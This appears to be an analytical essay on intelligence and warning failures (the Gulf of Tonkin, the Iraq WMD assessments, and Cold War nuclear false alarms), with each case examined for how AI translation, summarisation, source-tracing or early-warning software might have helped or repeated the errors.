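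McNamara's conduct that afternoon suggests otherwise. He asked Sharp whether there had been an attack, and was prepared to wait for a definite report. Giles argues that the translation was not decisive, and quotes McNamara's 1968 testimony that it "was not the deciding factor". Hanyok points out that a friendly senator said those words and McNamara only agreed. McNamara also testified that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts, but he said so four years later, to the same senator, and the telephone records from the day are better evidence.

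In a similar incident six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military prepared another strike. A search the next day found no wreckage or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

If someone had convinced Johnson an hour before take-off on 4 August that the report of an attack was false, he would probably have cancelled the strikes, so the report was a mistaken trigger for them. It was closer to a pretext for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. Johnson already wanted the resolution and would very likely have used a later incident to get it, such as the Viet Cong attack on the Bien Hoa air base in November.

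### The hours available for checking

The best chance to stop the strikes was between 3:33 and 5:23 p.m., when somebody needed to compare NSA's translation with San Miguel's and check the time on the original message. The Americans already had all of this material, as well as Phu Bai's report about the tow, which was five hours old. But Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that everyone demanded the intercepts quickly and did not want anybody to take time to analyse them. He also recalled that officials kept their doubts to themselves because Johnson disliked uncertainty.

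Even after 5:23, six hours remained before take-off. The sun rose over the gulf at about 6:30 p.m. Washington time, so aircraft could have spent five hours looking for wreckage, as Herrick had suggested. Ten hours passed between his message of doubt and the launch. No attack was under way by then, and a reprisal could have waited another day without putting the ships at greater risk.

### What AI would fix and what it would repeat

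AI transcription of speech would have made no difference in 1964. According to the 1967 letter that Hanyok quotes, operators had typed out all the relevant messages from enciphered Morse, and there was no plain voice traffic about the attacks. Error rates on noisy speech would matter a great deal, however, in a war fought over voice radio.

Translation software would have helped with the workload. NSA's crisis desk probably had fewer than ten people, working 12- to 16-hour shifts, and some of the linguists were only a year or two out of language school. A language model could have translated each intercept as it arrived, instead of delaying the refuelling version for hours. It would probably not have mistranslated *dong chi* ("comrades") as "ships", since it is an everyday word. It could also have sorted the reports by the time of the original message and listed the contradictions, a tedious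 job that nobody did that afternoon.

The misreading of *hanh quan* would be harder to prevent, because a model cannot translate the half of a message that nobody intercepted. If it also had the reports from 2 August, they could lead it, as they led the Marines, to choose "military operations" and supply the missing target. Summarising carries a similar risk, because a summary is likely to merge two short messages on the same subject, sent minutes apart, into one account.

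A model would also not protect against a loaded question. On 6 August NSA asked for proof of an attack, and a model given that request might well pick out the same six reports and write them up more persuasively. An ordinary summary of the traffic would not mention the silence unless someone had asked what traffic a real attack should have produced.

These are judgements from the record, not measured error rates. Researchers could test a model properly with the files the NSA released in 2005 and 2006, by giving it the reports that had arrived by 5 p.m., in order, and asking whether there had been an attack. They would have to disguise the names and dates, because current models have almost certainly learned from their training data that there was no attack.

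## Iraq's supposed weapons, 2002–2003

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and was hiding factories for them on trucks. American and British troops invaded six weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country afterwards, found no mobile factories, no stocks of biological weapons and no nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

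Powell's speech drew on a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case depended on an informant and a shipment of metal tubes. Forged papers about uranium became nearly as famous. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Its *Case Study* (2005) traces how all three pieces of evidence arose and were disproved.

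### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, but would not let Americans interview him. The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described seven mobile production units, three of them already used to make biological agents, and an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers.

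Nobody at the DIA tried to find out whether he was honest. Officials there saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the question to analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and they thought it was.

The doubts came mostly from people who had dealt with him. An American officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

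Even so, official wording became firmer. The first four rows of the table come from the WMD Commission, and the last comes from *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a page on the campaigning website Leading to War.

| Date | Claim about Iraq's biological weapons |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which the agencies "cannot confirm" |
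| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts judge that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, the CIA director, tells senators "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | The agencies state with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |
| January 2003 | Bush tells Congress "from three Iraqi defectors we know" about the mobile laboratories |

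Only three informants besides Curveball had reported on mobile facilities, with one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The agencies cited "multiple sensitive sources" in the October estimate and described Curveball as "credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

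Around the time the estimate went to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with German intelligence had lunch with a German intelligence representative. The German called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and warned that the Germans would deny saying so. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other good sources.

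On 19 December one of the chief's subordinates argued with a CIA analyst about Curveball. According to Leading to War, the analyst said in one such meeting that many of Curveball's details were on the internet, and the subordinate shouted back that Curveball had found them there too. The official who had called the December meeting sided with the analyst. His memorandum listed five reasons to believe Curveball and put the main doubts further down. The WMD Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it moved up the hierarchy.

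The participants disagree about what happened next. The division chief remembered cutting Curveball's material from a draft of Powell's speech, warning the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and raising the problem with Tenet by phone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet said they had not discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, though he had spent days trying to remove weak claims from the speech.

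Drogin and Goetz, reporting for the Los Angeles Times, interviewed five senior German intelligence officials, who said they had warned the Americans. They also said that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. The officials had reputations to protect, and before the war their service had officially stood by his reports and agreed to their public use.

After the invasion, American analysts found Curveball's former supervisors and family. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said it had started the secret programme. Travel records showed he had been abroad at the time of the 1998 accident. Two trailers captured by troops turned out to be for making hydrogen. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May and suspected he had lied to get asylum.

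### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy from Hong Kong, according to the New York Times. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely rocket casings. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors about an 81-millimetre rocket made from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions.

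The Army's experts on conventional weapons reassured the CIA by calling the tubes' use in rockets "highly unlikely". Those experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in an August 2001 report. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as suspiciously high. An American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes made to looser specifications.

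Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. CIA analysts called this a cover story and counted it as support for their theory. But a guilty government and an innocent one would both have said the tubes were for rockets, so under Bayes' rule the statement should have left the odds of guilt roughly unchanged.

In this case the estimate did record the dissent, with both the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreeing about the tubes. But the phrase "most agencies believe" gave agencies without nuclear expertise the same weight as the department that had it. The Department of Energy also weakened its own dissent by agreeing, on other, thinner evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

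Powell told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, then argued that they were for centrifuges. Other officials played down the dissent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found that the evidence there fitted the rocket explanation. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq had fooled the inspectors. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

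### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. One report included what was supposedly the exact text of the agreement. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about it. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He also said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium.

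On 9 October 2002, just after the agencies had finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers about the deal. State Department analysts expressed serious doubts about them that month. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies until several months later. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what nuclear evidence there was besides the tubes, and the CIA analysts cited the uranium without mentioning the doubts. Bush used the uranium claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January, attributing it to the British government. Powell left it out of his speech a week later.

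The IAEA recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it examined them. The letterhead was wrong, the signatures were fake, and the text cited an out-of-date law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei reported the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April.

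Exposing the papers had little effect, partly because few people had relied on them. The agencies had left the uranium claim out of the estimate's key judgements, and only the Department of Energy had given it much weight. But by then the inspectors had also rejected the tubes, which were the main nuclear evidence.

A safeguard that only detects fakes would have caught one of these three errors, the forged Niger papers. The tubes were real. Curveball's reports came from real interviews, so a perfect provenance record would have led back to a man who was lying. Exposing him required checking his employment and travel. Detection also doesn't help if nobody has to act on it. The State Department's doubts about the Niger papers did not require anyone at the CIA to look at them, nor did the IAEA's finding require anyone to reopen the nuclear judgement before the invasion.

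### What the inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee interviewed more than 200 people for its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). It found that most of the estimate's major key judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. It blamed "group think" among analysts, who had assumed that Iraq had weapons programmes and treated informants who denied it as liars or ignorant. Managers did not use the agencies' own procedures for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a team to argue the opposite case.

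The Butler Committee's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) prints secret British assessments side by side with the dossier that the government published on 24 September 2002. On 9 September, British intelligence had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological agents "either from pre-Gulf War stocks or more recent production". In the dossier, the government dropped the uncertainty about recent production and stated that Iraq's capability "has included recent production".

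Butler found no deliberate distortion, but said the dossier's lack of clear warnings about the limits of the intelligence was a serious weakness. He also judged the British claim that Iraq had sought African uranium to be well founded, because it had not relied on the forged papers. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

The WMD Commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements, the Arms Control Association reported. Like the Senate committee, the commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's conclusions. But it accepted that the expectation of war had made analysts readier to believe weak evidence and assume the worst.

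Critics objected that the American inquiries had not examined the politicians. The WMD Commission acknowledged that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Senate committee postponed its review of officials' public statements, and the White House refused to show it the president's daily intelligence briefs. When the committee published its last reports in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

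### Misled leaders, or a decision already made?

One reading is that analysts misled their leaders. The estimate was much more confident than the evidence allowed, and the worst doubts about Curveball never reached Powell. Other major intelligence services also believed Iraq had weapons. The WMD Commission attributes some of that agreement to circular reporting, because the services had shared reports without revealing their sources.

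The other reading is that leaders had decided on war and wanted supporting material. The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, before the agencies had prepared a classified estimate. The agencies produced the estimate because a senator requested it in September, with a three-week deadline. A government still trying to establish the facts would more likely have asked for the estimate first. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the October estimate with earlier assessments and concludes that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers.

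The inquiries' finding on pressure is weaker than it seems because it relies heavily on analysts' own accounts. An analyst who has absorbed the office view may not feel any pressure. One senior intelligence officer described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts had come to think war was inevitable, though he did not believe that it had dictated their conclusions. After the war, two CIA analysts who pushed for corrections had to leave the weapons centre. Such conformity also existed outside the work on Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analytic directorate.

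The Niger papers are close to a real test of what leaders would have done if they had learned the truth just before the attack. Bush learned that the papers were forged and that inspectors had rejected another piece of nuclear evidence, and he still went ahead. He and his advisers probably still believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so this does not show that they would have invaded a country they knew had none. The general belief that Iraq had banned weapons was probably a sincere mistake, but by March 2003 the nuclear evidence had become closer to a pretext.

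### How summaries lose doubts

Many of the caveats disappeared during ordinary editing. The agencies were drafting the public paper and the classified estimate at the same time, and when they tried to make the two consistent, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the key judgements. The agencies admitted on page 13 of the 90-page estimate that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it. Headlines in the president's daily briefs were sometimes more alarming than the articles below them, and a run of articles based on one source gave the impression of growing confirmation.

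Language models now do this kind of condensing. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how well they preserve the limits of a finding. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They then checked whether the conclusions had become broader in any of three ways:

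- a result about particular patients became a statement about patients in general
- the past tense became the present
- a finding became a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 80 when the prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 with the same instruction. The instruction seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose count fell from 31 to 24. Overall, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Setting the models to give their least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

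Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by two of the GPT models and DeepSeek with medical experts' summaries of the same full articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

The change of tense is especially relevant to Iraq. Most of what the agencies knew dated from before 1991, and in the estimate they turned it into a statement that Iraq "has" weapons. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about intelligence work, because a broader sentence is not necessarily false and the human comparison was with specialists writing for other specialists. The newest models tested were those available in March 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages should not be applied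 to current systems. The effect of the accuracy instruction is still a reason for an agency to test its own model on its own documents before relying on a prompt to preserve caveats.

Even a low error rate adds up when one summary feeds into the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each summary has a 10% chance of losing a particular caveat. A claim that goes from an informant's report to an agency paper, an estimate, its key judgements, a briefing and a speech passes through five rewrites. The caveat survives all of them with probability

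$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

### Tracing claims to their sources

AI could also reduce this loss. In 2005 the WMD Commission complained that the agencies could not electronically track which sources a finished paper or briefing relied on. Analysts had to remember that the DIA had declared an informant a fabricator, and then recognise that an unsigned report came from that person. A DIA official who knew the informant was a fabricator attended two meetings on Powell's speech without realising that it used the informant's claims.

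Software that linked each sentence to its source would have caught that. A well-kept database could do much of this work, but a language model could also make comparisons that people had no time for or did not think of. It could have matched the tubes to the rocket in Iraq's 1996 declaration, noticed that the Wednesday date was impossible, and listed every agency's dissent beside the sentence it disputed.

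An AI system would have needed access to the files. The Army's rocket experts said they had not received the report with the dimensions, and the CIA shared its operational messages about Curveball with its own analysts but not with those at other agencies. Foreign services also concealed the identities of some informants, so no software could have determined whether two of them were the same person.

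Access alone would not have been enough either, because the CIA's own analysts knew about the wall, the hangover and the warning from another service, and explained them away. An automatic flag would have given them no new information, and a model trained on their earlier reports might well have suggested the cover story.

Powell, by contrast, was looking for weak claims to remove. A source list for the claim about mobile laboratories would have shown him that about 100 reports came from one man, whom the Americans had not been allowed to question, and three came from other people, one of whom was a known fabricator.

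## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979–1995

Powell had several days to look for weak claims in his speech, but an officer who sees incoming missiles on a warning screen has only minutes to check the evidence. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems raised four well-known false alarms of nuclear attack. None involved forged evidence, but an honest misreading of any of them could have triggered military escalation.

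Ambiguous readings were common. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars to track the missile afterwards. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, records that in the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers at NORAD and other command posts held 3,703 conference calls about routine readings and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers. Nobody had ever called the final kind of conference, which includes the president.

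### The training tape, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and NORAD took eight minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to the National Security Archive. Earlier false alarms had looked like glitches, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes this one as having the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

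*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that in November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack, which staff were using to test NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live display. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Officers ended the alarm after checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches.

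The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that staff would no longer test software on the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that this kind of false alarm should not recur.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev's concern was reasonable, because Soviet officers might have seen American aircraft taking off and raised their own alert in response. When reporters asked about this risk the following year, a US defence official said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

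### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what their computer was transmitting.

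*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of the alarms from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The screen cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but at 2:31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles at 2:37, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

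Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

- the satellites and radars showed no missiles
- the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack
- different command posts were seeing different numbers

Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first display and about when a land-based missile launched at 2:25 would have arrived. The senators accepted that the officer had called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* rejects this explanation as too generous, since NORAD had already reported several times that there was no attack. The operators were following checklists, none of which covered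 what to do when they did not trust the machine.

During one of these alarms Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that 250 missiles were coming, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates's memoirs place this in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because the calls came at about 3 a.m. and the figure 2,200 consists entirely of twos and zeros.

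On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the displays again showed false missiles. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and ended the alert 17 minutes after the first false display. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the filler messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

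Senators Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985 GAO officials testified that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that many steps remained before anyone could have ordered a launch. But both alarms came on quiet days, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist quoted by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have gone further during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

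### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. The system's satellites had been in service for less than a year. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, also had the satellite's visual picture, which did not confirm any launch. He reported that the alarm was false. Investigators found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

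Petrov later gave other reasons for his judgement. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, a real one would have involved more than a few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) repeats the popular account, in which Petrov saved the world by not reporting an attack.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks this exaggerates the danger. The computer had apparently sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Even if they had believed it, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so they did not have to decide on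 retaliation within the half-hour flight of an American missile. Podvig relies partly on memoirs and interviews, because almost no documents on these incidents are available, but the procedure Podvig describes also fits an earlier case. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing a radar site to a party official ran its computer in training mode without telling anyone. An alarm about a Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

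On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the operators of the Russian radar that detected the rocket. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously launched from that site. If it had been a missile from a nearby submarine, Russian leaders would have had much less than half an hour to respond.

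President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military command. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed the story, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. It is not clear exactly who dismissed the alarm or when, but no account suggests that anyone issued the preliminary command.

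### RYaN and Able Archer

The Soviet leadership also looked for signs of an attack long before any launch. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB told officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual activity at blood banks. A computer model combined intelligence with economic, political and military data. It rated Soviet power against an American score of 100, according to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House panel. The KGB considered a score of 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerous.

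Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. An officer risked little by raising a false alarm but could look lazy for reporting nothing unusual. In a September 1984 letter, since published by the National Security Archive, the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, repeated that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". That instruction encouraged officers to report anything suspicious and gave them no reason to check whether it meant much.

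In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagrees. He argues that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise, that RYaN was still at an early stage, and that there is no good evidence that leaders in Moscow expected an attack. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet rocket forces at the time, later said that he had never come close to launching his weapons.

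The evidence for a raised alert is fairly good, but the evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first is weak. They could have been frightened without planning to attack. RYaN would not have reassured them, because a realistic exercise produces many of the same signs as preparations for war, just as the NORAD test software produced the same display as a real attack would have.

An AI model could now process far more indicators than the KGB's computer did. But if officers report only what looks alarming, more data will make the model more confident in a false conclusion. An agency could reduce the problem by requiring reports on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed. It could then check how often a supposed warning sign appears in an ordinary week.

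### How decision time divides up

For a country that intends to launch before the enemy's missiles land, the time left for a decision is

$$t_{\text{decision}} = t_{\text{flight}} - t_{\text{detection}} - t_{\text{assessment}} - t_{\text{briefing}} - t_{\text{launch}}$$

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at 4 a.m. and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

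By the 1970s, American satellites that detected the launch of a land-based missile could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, compared with about 15 from the older northern radars. Officers then had to assess whether the attack was real, find the president and explain the options. If he ordered a launch, the order had to reach the missile crews in time for them to carry it out. Gates wrote that Brzezinski expected Carter to have three to seven minutes to decide.

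The 30-minute flight in the table is realistic, but the other figures are only illustrative.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 min | 15 min | No |
| Detection | 2 min | 2 min | Very little |
| Assessment | 4 min | 4 min | Yes |
| Briefing | 4 min | 4 min | Partly |
| Sending the order and launching | 4 min | 4 min | Slightly |
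| Left for the decision | 16 min | 1 min | |

If software halved the time for assessment and briefing, it would save four minutes. Leaders would then have 20 minutes instead of 16 for a land-based missile, and five instead of one for a submarine-launched missile, where the saving matters most because the flight is shorter.

Physics limits the time available for warning, as Lin (2025) notes in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon, however good the software is.

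### Would AI give leaders more time or less?

Messmer argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because software can recognise patterns faster and analyse more data than people can. Messmer also warns of false alarms that operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. Shanahan, a retired American general, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association, 2025) that better warning could be stabilising, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making".

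Faster analysis could help if leaders use the minutes it saves to think, but planners could instead come to expect an earlier decision.

False alarms tend to be disproved if people wait. On 3 June 1980, NORAD reported that its sensors were clear three minutes after the first false display. A system that briefed the president within one minute would have reached Carter before that report. Brzezinski's decision to wait for confirmation before calling Carter helped in the same way. Faster assessment is useful only if it still includes the checks that expose a mistake.

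*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, cut the time to decide on a response from 15–30 minutes to under 10. That is probably too strong for an attack between continents, because satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glide weapon. But the defenders would lose much of the radar tracking that confirms an attack and shows where it is going, so a satellite's false alarm would be harder to rule out.

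A government can gain far more time by changing its plans than by buying software. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that in 1979 Odom argued against launching missiles on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough" and the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before launching made a false alarm much less dangerous, although in a real attack many Soviet missiles would have been destroyed first. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, but Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little.

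### Where AI could enter the warning system

AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that any government would let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Leaders do not want to give up their most important decision, and militaries want AI for jobs such as finding moving targets, which nuclear war plans rarely require. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. In this view, the main danger is that people may start a war because of an arms race, a misjudgement or too little time to decide.

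The argument is convincing about the launch decision, which several nuclear powers have also promised to leave to humans, but it does not settle what happens before that decision. In June 1980 people made every decision, and they still sent bomber crews to their aircraft twice because of a faulty number on a screen.

Shanahan is more concerned about these indirect routes. AI may help interpret satellite pictures, run conventional weapons or summarise intelligence, and the results may influence a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing AI was involved. Errors could also spread between connected systems. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others exchange data with them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A president would then at least know which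 reports to question, but might not have time to do so.

Lin proposes using a checklist to judge each use of AI separately. A use is less risky if, for example, mistakes would do little harm, people have time to review the output, or they can switch the AI off without losing the rest of the system. Managing forces in peacetime meets all six of Lin's conditions, the launch decision meets almost none, and monitoring, which includes early warning, is in between. In a provisional table, Lin rates monitoring as leaving people enough time to review AI output. That may be true of routine surveillance, but it is hardly true when a submarine-launched missile is five minutes from impact.

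*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also by Lin, notes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command and control. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, but he expected that it would almost certainly be used in neighbouring ones. In June 2026 AI Frontiers also wrote that militaries were adopting AI quickly for conventional war but not for nuclear decisions. But secret programmes could exist, and a government might not count an AI filter on satellite data as part of a nuclear decision.

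### Could a model recognise a new kind of false alarm?

No country has suffered an attack with nuclear missiles, so a warning model would have to learn to recognize one from missile tests and simulations. It would have many more examples of harmless events, as the 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months suggest.

Even a perfect record on those 3,703 events would not rule out future false alarms. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 0.08%, so at the same pace of roughly 2,500 events a year, the system could still raise up to about two false alarms a year. The calculation also assumes that future events will resemble past ones.

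Each of the four famous alarms involved something new to the people on duty, and AI would have helped with some more than others. In 1980 a model with direct access to the sensors would have detected no missiles, but so would a simple program that compared the sensor data with NORAD's messages. In 1995 software could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice if someone had entered it. The 1983 alarm is harder to judge. A model trained on years of satellite pictures might have recognised the misleading light, but the satellites had only just entered service, so no such pictures existed.

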